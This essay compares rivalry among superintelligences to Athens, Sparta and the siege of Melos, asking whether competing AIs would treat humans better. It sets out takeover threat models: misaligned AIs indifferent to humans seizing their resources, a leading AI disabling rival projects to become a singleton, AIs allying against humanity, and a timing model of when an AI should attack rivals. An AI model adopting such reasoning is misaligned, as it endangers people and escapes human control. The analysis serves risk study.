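# Would rival superintelligences restrain one another's treatment of humanity, as Sparta is said to have restrained Athens?

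## The comparison with Athens, Sparta and Melos

Protection by rivalry is the claim that competition among several very powerful AI systems would make each treat humans better than a lone AI would. The reasoning, which is older than AI, is that a ruler whose subjects can flee to a neighbour, or whose neighbour might invade, has reasons for moderation that a ruler of the whole world lacks. *What is a Singleton?* (2005), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, describes these checks among states. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by the economist Henry Thompson, presents a formal model in which a similar check works among AIs. Other writers expect rival AIs to divide humanity's resources between them, or to take no interest in humans at all.

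In 416 BC Athens destroyed the small island city of Melos, and Sparta, its great rival, did not intervene. In the comparison, rival AIs correspond to Athens and Sparta, and humans to weaker cities like Melos. The question is how much, if at all, Sparta's existence protected those cities, and whether rivalry between AIs would protect humans to the same extent.

### The war and the siege

The Peloponnesian War (431 to 404 BC) set two alliances against each other. Athens led the Delian League, and its navy controlled nearly all the Aegean islands. Sparta led the Peloponnesian League and was strongest on land. Most of the surviving account comes from Thucydides, an Athenian commander whom Athens exiled for twenty years after his command at Amphipolis. In his *History of the Peloponnesian War*, he counted twenty-seven years of war and insisted on including a period in the middle when the two sides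 were officially at peace.

That peace dates from 421 BC. Athens, Sparta and their allies swore not to bear arms against each other for fifty years, and to take their disputes to courts and oaths. Soon afterwards the two cities also made a fifty-year alliance. Each promised to help the other against an invader, and Athens promised to help Sparta if its slaves rebelled. Neither side trusted the arrangement for long. Sparta failed to keep some of its promises, and the Athenians grew suspicious. Thucydides wrote that for six years and ten months the two kept out of each other's territory while doing each other as much damage as they could elsewhere.

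Athens attacked Melos during those years, in 416, when Athens and Sparta were rivals but formally at peace. At about the time the siege began, Athenians based at Pylos took so much plunder from the Spartans that Sparta allowed its people to plunder Athenians in return. Even then, according to Thucydides, Sparta did not break off the treaty.

Melos was a Spartan colony and the only sizeable island in the Aegean that Athens did not control. It stayed neutral at the start of the war. In 426 BC Athens sent about 2,000 men to ravage its land, and a year or two later assessed it for a tribute of fifteen talents of silver, which the Melians did not pay. According to Thucydides, Athenian violence turned the Melians into open enemies. An inscription recording a Melian gift of silver to Sparta's war fund complicates this account a little, because historians disagree about whether the gift came before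 or after the raid.

The expedition of 416 was large for its target. Athens sent thirty ships of its own and eight from the islands of Chios and Lesbos. They carried 300 archers, twenty mounted archers, about 1,500 allied hoplites (heavy infantry) and Athenian hoplites, who number 1,200 in Rex Warner's and Charles Forster Smith's translations and 1,600 in Richard Crawley's. The generals, Cleomedes and Tisias, camped on the island and sent envoys before doing any harm. The envoys demanded that Melos join the Athenian alliance and pay tribute. In return, the Melians would keep their land and property. If they refused, they would face a siege.

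The city's leaders, who had kept the envoys away from the ordinary citizens, refused on the city's behalf. They asked to remain neutral and put their trust in the gods and in Sparta, which sent no help that Thucydides records. The Athenians then built a wall around the city, left a garrison to blockade it by land and sea, and took most of the army home. The Melians twice captured part of the Athenian lines, and the first time they brought in grain. Athens sent reinforcements. There was also some treachery inside the city, and in the winter the Melians surrendered unconditionally. According to Thucydides, the Athenians killed all the grown men they captured, sold the women and children as slaves, and later sent 500 colonists to settle the island.

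Thucydides placed the famous Melian Dialogue, a debate between the Athenian envoys and the Melian leaders, between his accounts of the landing and the siege. The Athenians dismiss appeals to justice because, they say, "the strong do what they can and the weak suffer what they must." Thucydides composed the dialogue himself. He was in exile at the time and did not hear the talks. The ancient critic Dionysius of Halicarnassus found it incredible that Athenian generals would speak this way, and the nineteenth-century historian George Grote considered the speeches a dramatic invention.

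The classicist Brian Bosworth (2009) pays more attention to the dialogue's setting in *The Humanitarian Aspect of the Melian Dialogue*. The Athenian assembly had already voted for the expedition and chosen its commanders, so the envoys had no power to call it off. They could usefully discuss only whether the Melians would give in before the fighting or after it. Bosworth also guesses that dozens of Melians were in the room, enough for the details to become widely known. On that reading, the demand and the refusal may well be historical, and only the wording is Thucydides' own. It still seems unwise to treat the famous sentence as a record of Athenian policy rather than as evidence of how a well-placed contemporary thought great powers reason.

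### Superintelligences in the Greek roles

A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than humans at nearly every intellectual task. A chess program that beats every human player doesn't qualify, because it excels at only one task. Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence*, quoted in AISafety.info's *What is "superintelligence"?*, gives a similar definition that would also include an enhanced human.

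A misaligned AI is one whose goals differ from what humans want and that gives human welfare no weight for its own sake. Thompson sets that weight at exactly zero, which makes the AI indifferent to humans rather than hateful. In his running example, an AI wants to make as many paperclips as possible and needs zinc that humans own. It can buy the zinc or steal it, and it does whichever yields more paperclips. Many AI-safety researchers expect some conflict of this sort from almost any capable AI because resources are useful for nearly every goal, an idea they call the instrumental convergence thesis. Some writers use "misaligned" more loosely, for any AI that departs from its designers' intentions. The zero-weight version is the hard case because such an AI will treat people well only when doing so is to its own advantage.

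A multipolar world is one with several powers, none of which can dominate the rest. The powers might be AI systems acting alone or AI-human blocs, such as a government and the AI systems it directs or depends on. Scholars of international relations often reserve "multipolar" for three or more centres of power and call a world with two "bipolar", though some people apply "multipolar" to any world with more than one (EA Forum, 2021). Greece in 416 was closer to bipolar in the strict sense, but it counts as multipolar in the looser one. LessWrong's *Multipolar Scenarios* uses a still broader definition, in which no single AI or agent takes over the world. That would include a world with one dominant AI that had not taken over, where there would be no rivalry to protect anybody.

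A singleton is a single decision-maker that faces no rival able to resist it. Bostrom coined this use of the word and meant it to be abstract. A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, and a superintelligent machine that nobody could threaten would all qualify. If every powerful agent came to hold the same goals, or to obey one code that they all enforced on each other, Bostrom would count the whole group as a singleton, so even a thousand separate AIs could amount to one from humans' point of view.

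In this comparison, humanity is Melos, the weaker third party that is not one of the competing powers. Athens is whichever AI has a given group of humans within its reach, and Sparta is the other AIs or AI-human blocs. The same AI can therefore be Athens to one group of people and Sparta to another.

The comparison is inexact in some ways. Athenians, Spartans and Melians all spoke Greek and honoured the same gods, and the Melians could appeal to Sparta as kin. A misaligned AI has no kin among humans, though an AI-human bloc might, since some of its members would be people with friends, relatives or fellow citizens on the other side. The scale also differs. Melos was one small city among many, and Greek life went on without it, but if all of humanity is in the position of Melos, there are no other humans to carry on.

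### Five premises and the opposing hypothesis

The claim that rivalry would protect humanity means only that humans would do better among rival AIs than under a lone one, which could still leave them badly off. How much better they would do could also vary. Athens could have left Melos alone, taxed it or destroyed it, and its envoys argued that taxing it was better for both sides than destroying it, since Athens would profit from a surviving Melos. If rivalry led AIs to demand tribute from humans instead of destroying them, the claim would be correct, though few of the people paying would consider that a good outcome.

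In a 2005 note, Bostrom lists several ways in which a plurality of states limits the damage when one of them turns bad. Other states may invade or intervene, some of the population may emigrate, better technology may arrive from abroad, and flourishing neighbours may inspire reform or revolution. None of this would be possible under a bad singleton. Bostrom was writing about states in general, and he also saw benefits in a singleton. He thought a good one could prevent arms races and a wasteful scramble for space, and that a singleton of some kind would more likely than not emerge eventually.

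Thompson applies the emigration argument to AIs too strong for humans to punish. If the local AI takes too much, people leave for a rival, leaving the local AI less to take the next year. Even an AI that cares only about paperclips would then hold back, because it could make more paperclips in the long run.

Joined to the Greek precedent, the hope comes to five premises:

1. Sparta's rivalry restrained Athens.
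2. There would be several AI powers of comparable strength.
3. They would stay rivals and not combine.
4. Some rival would gain from humans being treated well.
5. That gain would be large enough to change how humans are treated.

Unlike the other premises, the first, that Sparta restrained Athens, is a precedent. It gives a reason to believe that rivalry between great powers can protect the weak at all. If it is false, the comparison loses its best-known example, but rival AIs might still protect humans for reasons that did not apply in Greece. Even if it is true, the question remains open, because AIs might lack whatever restrained Athens.

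The argument needs all four of premises 2 to 5. With only one power, there is no rivalry. If several powers combine, humans again face what is in effect a singleton. If no power gains from treating humans decently, rivalry gives none of them a reason to do so. The gain may also be real but too small to change how they act. Someone who gives each premise a 70 per cent chance, assuming the ones before it hold, should give all four together about 24 per cent.

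A broken link would not by itself mean disaster, though. Thompson also models an AI with no rivals and people who cannot leave. He argues that if the AI is patient enough, it will still spare them, because ruined people produce nothing worth taking. Humans fare worse in this model than under competition, but they survive. If he is right, rivalry would improve how humans fare, but their survival may not depend on it. Anyone who expects a lone AI to wipe humans out will think rivalry makes a much bigger difference.

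The opposing hypothesis is that humans would be bystanders whose fate matters to none of the competing powers, whatever humans declare. This is fully compatible with premises 2 and 3. Even if several superintelligences were evenly matched, bitterly hostile to one another and competing for energy, raw materials and computing hardware, none would get stronger by sheltering humans or weaker by losing them to a rival, so premise 4 would be false. In a milder version, humans are worth something to at least one of the AIs, but premise 5 is false because what humans can offer is trivial compared with everything else at stake.

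A neutral, such as Melos, declares that it will join neither side and asks to be left alone, and the great powers may care a good deal about its choice. The bystander hypothesis supposes that no superintelligence would care enough to ask which side humans were on. Humans might not be left in peace even as bystanders, because they live on land, use power and own zinc, and an AI that wanted those things could take them without having any view about humans.

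The hypothesis also differs from the objection to premise 3 that rival AIs would make a deal at humanity's expense. One post that LessWrong files under multipolar scenarios makes a case for misaligned AIs allying against humans. In that scenario, the AIs pay close attention to humans, as something to divide or as a common obstacle. But humans can be harmed as bystanders without any such deal, if they are in the way while the AIs fight each other to the end.

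## Whether Sparta restrained Athens

Sparta did nothing to restrain Athens at Melos, as the Athenian envoys had predicted before the siege began. Premise 1 therefore fails in the case that gives the comparison its name. A few times elsewhere in the war, one side treated a weaker city mildly because harshness would have helped its rival. At other times the rivalry made no difference or got people killed.

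### Why the envoys did not fear Sparta

Early in the dialogue, the Melians warn that Athens may fall one day and will then want the principle that anyone in danger should be treated fairly. The Athenian envoys reply that this does not frighten them, because a ruling power such as Sparta is not so terrible to those it defeats. They are more afraid that their own subjects might rise up and overpower them. In Rex Warner's translation of Thucydides, they add that Sparta does not concern them at the moment, which fits the formal peace between the two cities.

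Historians have long argued about whether Thucydides wrote this passage after 404 BC, when Sparta had beaten Athens and spared it. If he did, the envoys' confidence reflects his hindsight. Bosworth thinks the passage fits the war years just as well, because Athens might have lost a land war while its empire was intact and then negotiated with Sparta rather than with its own angry allies. On either dating, a well-informed Athenian thought that the main check on Athens came from the people it already ruled. At Melos, that check hurt the weaker party, because the envoys worried that Athens' subjects would see a free Melos as a sign of Athenian weakness.

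Later in the debate, the Melians bring up Sparta again, arguing first that it would disgrace itself by abandoning its kin. The Athenian envoys answer that Spartans behave very well among themselves, but in dealing with others they call whatever they like honourable and whatever suits them just.

The Melians then argue that Sparta has an interest in helping them, as it must if rivalry is to protect them. If Sparta betrays its own colonists, they say, its friends in Greece will stop trusting it and its enemies will benefit. The Athenian envoys do not deny this, but reply that self-interest usually means staying safe, that helping Melos would be dangerous, and that Spartans avoid danger whenever they can.

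Most of the remaining exchange is about whether Sparta could help if it wanted to. The Melians point out that their island is close to the Peloponnese. The envoys reply that a potential ally considers whether it would have the stronger force and pays little attention to the goodwill of those asking for help. They say Sparta trusts its own resources so little that it attacks even a neighbour only with many allies, and is unlikely to cross to an island while Athens controls the sea. The Melians suggest that Sparta could send others, whose ships might evade the Athenians in the wide Cretan Sea, or that it could invade Athenian territory and stir up the Athenian allies whom the Spartan general Brasidas had not reached in an earlier campaign.

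The Athenian envoys concede that Sparta might try such a diversion, but they say it would not save Melos because the Athenians "never once yet withdrew from a siege for fear of any." This claim goes further than their other replies. It implies that Spartan intervention would not have changed the outcome. However, it is a boast by negotiators who wanted a quick surrender, and Sparta never tested it at Melos.

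Recht (2022), in *Thucydides at Melos*, points out another restraint on Sparta that the envoys don't mention, its fear of the helots. The helots were a large enslaved population who farmed the land that the Spartans lived off. If the Spartans stayed away too long, the helots might seize the land or help outsiders to take it, and Recht lists several passages in which this fear affects Spartan foreign policy. A war over Melos would have sent soldiers away from home and put at risk Athens's promise, made in 421, to help against a slave revolt.

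### What Sparta did during the siege

Sparta retaliated against Athens during the siege, but for the raids from Pylos and not because of Melos. According to Thucydides, Corinth also went to war with Athens over private quarrels, while the other Peloponnesians took no action. That winter, while Melos was still holding out, the Spartans set off to invade neighbouring Argos but went home because the sacrifices at the border were unfavourable. So Sparta had men ready to march and, since the Melians resisted for more than six months, plenty of time to use them.

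The Athenians acted as if they expected no one to rescue Melos when they took most of their army home. Bosworth puts the island's population at perhaps 3,000 and thinks the force left behind was probably about as large as its entire male population. That force was large enough to starve a small town but would have been a weak defence against a relief army, although Athens could hope to stop one at sea.

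Athens offered Melos fairly mild terms at the start, and its envoys explained that Athens would profit if Melos survived. Someone defending premise 1 might cite these terms, but the envoys' reason would have been just as good if Sparta had not existed. Thompson's AI with no rivals spares people for much the same reason.

Athens left Melos alone for most of the ten years after the raid of 426. Fear of provoking Sparta may be part of the reason, but for half of that time Athens was fighting Sparta and had other uses for its ships. Athens sent its large expedition to Melos during the peace with Sparta. If Sparta protected Melos in those years, it probably did so by keeping Athens busy.

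### Mytilene's common people

Mytilene, the chief city of the island of Lesbos, offers a better case for premise 1, from eleven years before the siege of Melos. It revolted from Athens in 428 and sought Sparta's help, but surrendered the next year before any effective help arrived. The furious Athenian assembly voted to kill all the men and enslave the women and children. By the next day many Athenians thought the decree cruel, and the assembly met again.

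Cleon, the politician who had proposed the decree, defended it. In the speech Thucydides gives him, he says he could make allowances for people who revolted because they could not bear Athenian rule or because the enemy forced them to. He says that neither excuse applies to Mytilene, and that no single city had ever done Athens so much harm.

Diodotus, who had opposed the killing at the first meeting, answered him. Like Cleon, he told the assembly to ignore pity, and he asked it to think about what would be useful. One of his arguments was that a rebel city that expects reasonable terms will surrender once it sees that it is losing, while it can still pay an indemnity and future tribute. If it expects death whatever it does, it will hold out to the end, and Athens will capture a ruined city after an expensive siege.

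His other main argument was that the common people of the subject cities were generally friendly to Athens. When the wealthy few revolted, the people either refused to join or turned against the rebels when they got the chance. At Mytilene they had handed over the city as soon as they had weapons. If Athens killed them anyway, the common people elsewhere would learn that loyalty earned them nothing, and they would side with the next revolt from the start. Thucydides has him end by claiming that sparing them was both the best policy for the future and the one that Athens' enemies should fear most.

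Diodotus narrowly won the vote, and a second ship arrived just in time to stop the massacre. Athens still executed somewhat more than 1,000 men as leaders of the revolt. It also pulled down Mytilene's walls, took its fleet and divided most of the land among Athenian owners.

Sparta's role was indirect. The argument about the cost of sieges holds even without a rival power, because a ruined city pays no tribute. The argument about the common people is stronger when there is a rival, because rebels supported by a Peloponnesian fleet are more dangerous than rebels on their own. It is hard to know how much either argument mattered to the voters, because the speeches are Thucydides' compositions, the vote was close, and some of those who changed their minds overnight may have done so out of shame.

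### Brasidas in the north

In 424 the rivalry had a more direct effect. Brasidas led a small army to the northern Aegean coast, where many cities paid tribute to Athens, and promised them freedom. At Acanthus, the first city he approached, he made a long speech about liberty but, as Bosworth points out, slipped in a reminder that the city's harvest was at his mercy. The Acanthians joined him.

Amphipolis was a much bigger prize. Thucydides himself commanded a few Athenian ships nearby and had influence in the region through his gold-mining rights. Brasidas feared that Thucydides would arrive and persuade the city to resist, so he offered it moderate terms. Anyone there, including the Athenians, could stay with their property and full rights, or leave within five days with their belongings. The city accepted, and Thucydides reached the coast that evening, too late to save it.

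This episode fits the hope that rivals will restrain one another better than any other in the war. Brasidas, a Spartan general, offered people better treatment because an Athenian general was on his way, and they had a real choice between the two. When other cities heard how mild Brasidas was, they wanted to revolt too.

Thucydides thought these cities had made a mistake, because they underestimated Athenian power and believed what they wanted to believe. Bosworth notes that Thucydides criticises them in almost the same language that the Athenian envoys use about the Melians, and that he calls some of what Brasidas told them attractive but untrue.

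Sparta's interest in the northern cities was also weak. Once Brasidas had won them, Sparta could trade them for peace. When he asked for more troops, Sparta's leaders refused. Some were jealous of him, and they were more interested in ending the war and recovering the soldiers Athens had captured at Sphacteria, near Pylos, the year before.

### Scione and Plataea

Scione suffered for its position on a peninsula that Athens could cut off. It revolted in 423 BC, two days after Athens and Sparta had agreed a truce. The Spartan general Brasidas slipped into the city, praised its people for choosing freedom without being forced, and said they would count as Sparta's truest friends. The Athenians voted, on Cleon's proposal, to destroy the city.

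Brasidas then took most of his troops inland to help the king of Macedon fight a separate war. According to Bosworth, he left 500 Peloponnesian and 300 local hoplites to defend Scione and its neighbour Mende, which had also revolted. Athens sent fifty warships and about 3,000 soldiers. The citizens of Mende quarrelled among themselves, and the city fell at once. The Athenian generals prevented a general massacre and let the citizens keep their property and their form of government.

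Scione held out under an Athenian blockade, and there is no record that Sparta tried to relieve it. In the peace treaty of 421, Sparta got Brasidas' men out and left everyone else in the city to the Athenians. Scione surrendered soon afterwards. The Athenians killed the men and enslaved the remaining women and children, though Brasidas had earlier moved some families to safety. The rivalry between Athens and Sparta had given Scione's people a reason to revolt, and without it they would probably have gone on paying tribute.

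Sparta and its allies besieged Plataea, a small ally of Athens near Thebes, for about two years. In 427, the same summer as the debate over Mytilene, its starving defenders surrendered on the promise of a fair trial. Five Spartan judges asked them only whether they had done anything to help Sparta or its allies in the present war. They had no good answer, so they appealed to justice and to their city's past services to Greece. The Thebans, their old enemies, spoke against them. The Spartans then asked each man the question again and killed everyone who could not say yes, at least 200 Plataeans and 25 Athenians. They enslaved the women.

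Thucydides thought the Spartans were so severe with the Plataeans mainly to please Thebes, which they considered useful in the war. Both great powers wanted allies, and Thebes, the more valuable ally in this case, wanted the Plataeans dead. Without Athens as a rival, Sparta might have had less reason to kill them.

### The return of the Melians and the sparing of Athens

In 405 BC, the Spartan admiral Lysander captured nearly all of the Athenian fleet at Aegospotami. On the night the news arrived, nobody in Athens slept. The Athenians expected to suffer what they had done to the Melians, the people of Scione and several others.

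As Lysander took control of the Aegean, he drove the Athenian colonists out of Melos and brought the surviving Melians home. He did the same for the people of Scione and Aegina, an island near Athens. Plutarch writes in *Life of Lysander* that all the Greeks were pleased to see this. He places it before Athens surrendered but after the Athenians could no longer stop it. The return helped those who had survived slavery or exile, but it came about eleven years too late to protect anyone from the massacre in 416.

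In the same account, Plutarch describes Lysander treating other cities harshly, replacing their governments with boards of ten men, killing or banishing many citizens, and expelling the whole population of Samos.

The Spartans then besieged Athens until hunger forced it to negotiate. The account closest in time is by Xenophon, an Athenian soldier and historian then in his twenties, and is translated in Livius' *Xenophon on the surrender of Athens*. Many Greek states, above all Corinth and Thebes, opposed peace and urged Sparta to destroy Athens. The Spartans said they would not enslave a city that had done so much for Greece at its time of greatest danger, the Persian invasions. They made Athens pull down its main fortifications, surrender all but twelve ships, take back its exiles and follow Sparta's lead in war.

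Later writers explained the decision differently. Plutarch tells of a Theban proposal to level Athens and leave its land for sheep to graze. At a banquet afterwards, a man sang a chorus from Euripides' *Electra*, and the allied leaders felt that it would be cruel to destroy a city that produced such poets. Polyaenus, in *Stratagems*, gives a strategic reason. In his version, Lysander argues that destroying Athens would make neighbouring Thebes stronger and more dangerous to Sparta, while a surviving Athens under rulers loyal to Sparta could keep watch on the Thebans.

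If Polyaenus's version is right, a third power's rise saved Athens. But he dedicated his book to the Roman emperors Antoninus and Verus more than 550 years after the event, and because the book is a collection of clever military tricks, he may have favored a clever motive. The terms fit his story fairly well, since they made Athens a dependent ally. We can't tell from these accounts whether the gratitude the Spartans expressed in public was sincere or a respectable cover for this motive.

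Later events do show that Greeks reasoned in this way. In 370 a Theban-led army invaded Spartan territory, and Spartan envoys went to Athens for help. Xenophon says in *Hellenica* that their strongest argument was that Sparta had once stopped Thebes from destroying Athens. Procles, from the small city of Phlius, told the Athenians that Thebes would march on them next if Sparta were out of the way, and that a nearby enemy would be worse than a distant one. The Athenians voted to send their full force. The expedition may not have achieved much, because Xenophon says that before it arrived the invaders were already short of food, losing men and keen to leave.

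If Lysander did want a counterweight to Thebes, his plan soon failed. He backed a junta in Athens, later known as the Thirty Tyrants, whose violence drove many democrats into exile. Sparta ordered other Greeks to send the exiles back. Thebes, which had just called for Athens to be destroyed, sheltered them, as did Argos and Megara, and the exiles later overthrew the junta. By 395, according to a note in a translation of Plutarch, Athens and Thebes were allies against Sparta. The exiles in Thebes are among the clearest Greek examples of exit, because they escaped one power by moving to a city that did not obey its orders.

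### What separated the spared from the destroyed

| City | Could its people still help the other side? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Mytilene, 427 | Not by then, but common people in other subject cities could | Athens killed over 1,000 rebels and spared the rest |
| Plataea, 427 | Hardly, and Thebes was more useful to Sparta | Sparta killed the men and enslaved the women |
| Amphipolis, 424 | Yes, with Athenian ships close by | Brasidas let people stay or leave with their property |
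| Mende, 423 | Yes, and its quarrelling citizens let Athens in | Athens left the citizens their property and government |
| Scione, 421 | No, it was under blockade and Sparta had given it up | Athens killed the men and enslaved the women and children |
| Melos, 416 | No, it was under blockade and Sparta stayed away | Athens killed the men and enslaved the women and children |
| Athens, 404 | Not at once, but it could be a useful ally later | Sparta took its walls and most of its ships but let it survive |

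Cities generally did better while they could still offer something to one side or deny it to the other. Scione could choose between the two sides in 423, when Brasidas wanted its support, but lost that choice once the Athenians had walled it in and Sparta had made peace.

Anger at prolonged resistance could explain part of the same pattern. Plataea, Scione and Melos all held out for months or years, while Amphipolis and Mende gave in quickly. But it cannot explain all of it, because Mytilene and Athens also endured sieges and most of their people lived. Seven cases are too few to establish more than a tendency, and nearly all of them come from one historian who chose what to describe.

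Concern about onlookers helped Mytilene, since Diodotus was thinking about people in other cities who might join a revolt. But Athens' subjects were watching Melos too, and the envoys wanted them to see what happened to an island that refused to submit. At Plataea the onlookers who mattered were the Thebans, and they wanted the Plataeans executed. A power competing for followers has reason to treat people well when they come over to it, and may have just as much reason to make an example of those who refuse.

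The Greek record therefore supports only a much narrower version of Premise 1, that rivalry restrained Athens and Sparta when cruelty would have pushed useful people towards the other side. The Melians had little that Sparta needed and no way to deliver it through an Athenian blockade. For the Greek record to support the hope about AI, humans would need to have something a rival AI wanted and still be able to deliver it after the AI that controlled them had turned against them.

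## Whether there would be several AI systems of comparable power

Today's leading AI companies are close enough for premise 2 to hold among them. Whether it would hold among superintelligences depends on how fast AI is improving when one of them pulls ahead, because a lead of a few months matters more when progress is faster.

### Bostrom's case for a single winner

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that the first project to build a superintelligence may well gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead big enough to take over the world. He argues that its AI could then disable the competing projects and become a singleton, a single decision-maker at the global level.

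One of Bostrom's examples is a race between two projects six months apart. Each AI needs a year to get from human-level ability to strong superintelligence. It spends the first nine months reaching what he calls the crossover point, after which the AI does most of the work of improving itself, and three months on the rest. The leader finishes in month 12. The follower, which started in month 6, doesn't reach the crossover point until month 15.

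Countries with big leads over their neighbours have often not used them to take over the world. Bostrom thinks this is partly because people have limited ambitions, get confused and find it hard to coordinate, and he expects these limits to hold back an AI much less. He also thinks an AI project would keep its secrets better than a human organisation, because the parts of an AI share the same goals and have no reason to defect. Even a rival that learned the leader's method would need time to switch to it.

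*Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (Wu, 2022), a student dissertation, answers these arguments one at a time. If the climb to superintelligence is slow, rivals have time to make their own breakthroughs. They can work from the same published science, so they don't need to steal the leader's secrets. The leader may also hit a bottleneck while others catch up, or may not know that some of its competitors exist.

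Wu's best point is that a discovery takes time to bring power, and in that time rivals need only find a way to resist, which Wu thinks is usually quicker than finding a way to dominate. Hahn and Strassmann discovered nuclear fission in 1938, but the first atomic bomb did not explode until July 1945, and even then the United States did not rule the world. The bomb is an ambiguous example, though. Wu thinks the American lead over the Soviet Union was too small for domination, but the human inhibitions on Bostrom's list could also explain why the United States held back.

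Wu also argues that physical limits such as energy would slow the leader down. Wu estimates that AlphaGo used more than 164,000 watts in 2016, compared with about 20 for a human brain. These limits would also slow the followers, so they wouldn't shorten the leader's head start. They would still help to preserve parity, because a head start gives less of an advantage when everyone is moving slowly. Wu concludes only that several competing AIs are a real possibility, which is not enough to establish premise 2.

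### How a lead in months becomes a lead in power

Suppose two AIs improve along the same path, one some months behind the other, and capability doubles at a steady rate. The leader is then ahead by a factor of 2 raised to the power of the lead divided by the doubling time. With a three-month lead and a four-month doubling time, the leader is 2 to the power of 0.75, or about 1.7, times as capable. If capability doubles every month, the same lead makes it 8 times as capable.

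| Doubling time | Three-month lead | Six-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| 4 months | 1.7 times | 2.8 times |
| 2 months | 2.8 times | 8 times |
| 1 month | 8 times | 64 times |

The gap can therefore widen even if the follower makes no mistakes. Suppose an AI's capability doubles every four months until it can do most AI research by itself, and every month after that. The leader reaches that point first, when it is 1.7 times as capable as the follower. The follower reaches it three months later, but by then the leader has doubled three times and is 8 times as capable. From then on they improve at the same rate, so the leader remains 8 times as capable.

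The length of the tasks that AI systems can do on their own currently doubles about every four months, according to Globaia, a website that charts AI progress. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many tests, has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, estimates that a gain of five points on Anthropic's version of this index roughly doubles the chance of success at a given task. At 14 points a year, that gain would also take a little over four months.

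It is much harder to say how large a lead would be decisive. If one AI could handle projects that take a person a month and another could handle ones that take eight, the second would be far more useful, but it wouldn't obviously be able to conquer the first.

### Attack, defence and lag

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in a draft called *The Polarity Problem*, avoid that question by measuring everything in time. In their model, the first AI attacks every potential rival as soon as it can, and the second tries to complete a defence first. An attack permanently disables any AI that has no defence, and a completed defence works for good. The second AI starts later, by a period they call the lag. The first AI wins outright if

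attack time < lag + defence time.

If the follower is 60 days behind the leader, an attack takes 6 days and a defence takes 3, the leader wins easily, because its attack is over by day 6 and the follower's defence would not be ready until day 63. If the lag is 15 days, an attack takes 30 and a defence takes 3, the follower is safe by day 18 and both survive. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein run similar numbers with some uncertainty around each, and find that the chance of a single winner is close to 1 in the first case and about 0.003 in the second.

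The time an AI takes to become dangerous drops out of the formula, since it is the same for both AIs. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore disagree with Bostrom, who thinks progress that starts slowly and speeds up favours the leader. But they also say that more advanced AIs would attack and defend faster, in which case the same head start matters more, as in the table. With a lag of 90 days, an attack time of 200 days and a defence time of 30 days, both AIs survive, because 200 is more than 90 + 30. If both could work four times as fast with the same lag, an attack would take 50 days and a defence 7.5, and the leader would win because 50 is less than 90 + 7.5.

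To judge whether attack or defence takes longer, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein look to cybersecurity, where attackers seem to have the advantage when both sides spend little. If each side has the resources to find only one flaw in the defender's software, they will probably find different ones, and the attacker gets in through the flaw the defender missed. With enough resources, the defender can find and fix nearly all the flaws. Rich, well-prepared AIs might therefore be fairly safe from each other.

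In a second version of the model, the leader can choose not to attack. Suppose it values victory at 100, peace at 20 and a failed attack at 0. It should attack if its chance of winning is above 20 per cent. If retaliation or lost trade would lower the value of a failed attack to minus 300, it should attack only if its chance is above 80 per cent. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect leaders to attack almost always, unless failure would leave them much worse off.

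They also find two things that favour defence. An AI that doesn't know whether it is ahead has more to fear from being caught undefended. And an AI that wants to rule alone has to defeat every rival. If it has an 80 per cent chance of beating each of five rivals, and the fights are independent, it has only about a 33 per cent chance of beating them all.

The model assumes that AIs can't avoid a fight by bargaining, and that their first fight is decisive. If AIs could keep agreements, more of them might survive, but they might then combine against humans instead of competing with one another.

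### How close the leading developers are

OpenAI's GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year. Since Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, the lead has changed hands 17 times, and the median lead has lasted about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. Globaia counts changes in the leading laboratory instead of the leading model and finds 12 since March 2023. If the two counts cover the same releases, about five of the 17 changes were between models from the same company.

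The lead was still changing in late 2026. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on a separate index, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported. After releasing GPT-6.2, OpenAI had the second-ranked model on that index, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), which compiles it.

The ranking also depends on the task. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 69.9 per cent on a programming test, compared with 65.5 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 61.2 for Gemini 4 Carbon. Carbon led a test of office work. Fable 5.2 had a much larger lead over Astra, 64.9 per cent to 29.8, in a simulated test of controlling a two-armed robot.

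Open-weight models, which developers publish so that anyone with enough hardware can run them, show how far everyone else is behind the leaders. Raschka (2026) measured how long these models took to reach scores that proprietary models had already achieved (*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*). On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. With a four-month doubling time, a 93-day lag corresponds to a factor of about 1.7.

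The gap is wider in hacking, the skill that would matter most if AIs fought each other through computer networks. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Epoch AI's Barry, found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind the best closed ones. At the same doubling time, that is a factor of about 3. An AI that is behind in hacking might be unable to restrain a rival even if it is as capable in other ways, just as Sparta's strength on land did not help Melos, an island that Athens attacked by sea.

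These rankings leave out models that companies have not released. Anthropic finished training three such models between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. It later released a variant of the second, and Zvi thinks a stronger one remains in-house. Other companies may also have strong unreleased models, so the real gap could be larger or smaller than the gap between released models. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, this secrecy helps because an AI that can't tell whether it is ahead has less reason to attack.

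### How much of the research AI now does

The doubling time could fall sharply if AI takes over AI research, and there are signs that this has begun. According to internal estimates in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's coding agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October 2026, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 per cent. The agents were good at monitoring training runs and much worse at writing the code that serves models to users. *Research acceleration* describes humans as still central to the work.

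The evaluation group METR sent staff to work inside Anthropic for eleven weeks. They estimated that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and that AI caused most of the speed-up. Employees using the strongest internal model said, on average, that it made them about twelve times as productive. Either they were overestimating, or most of the extra work did not turn into better models.

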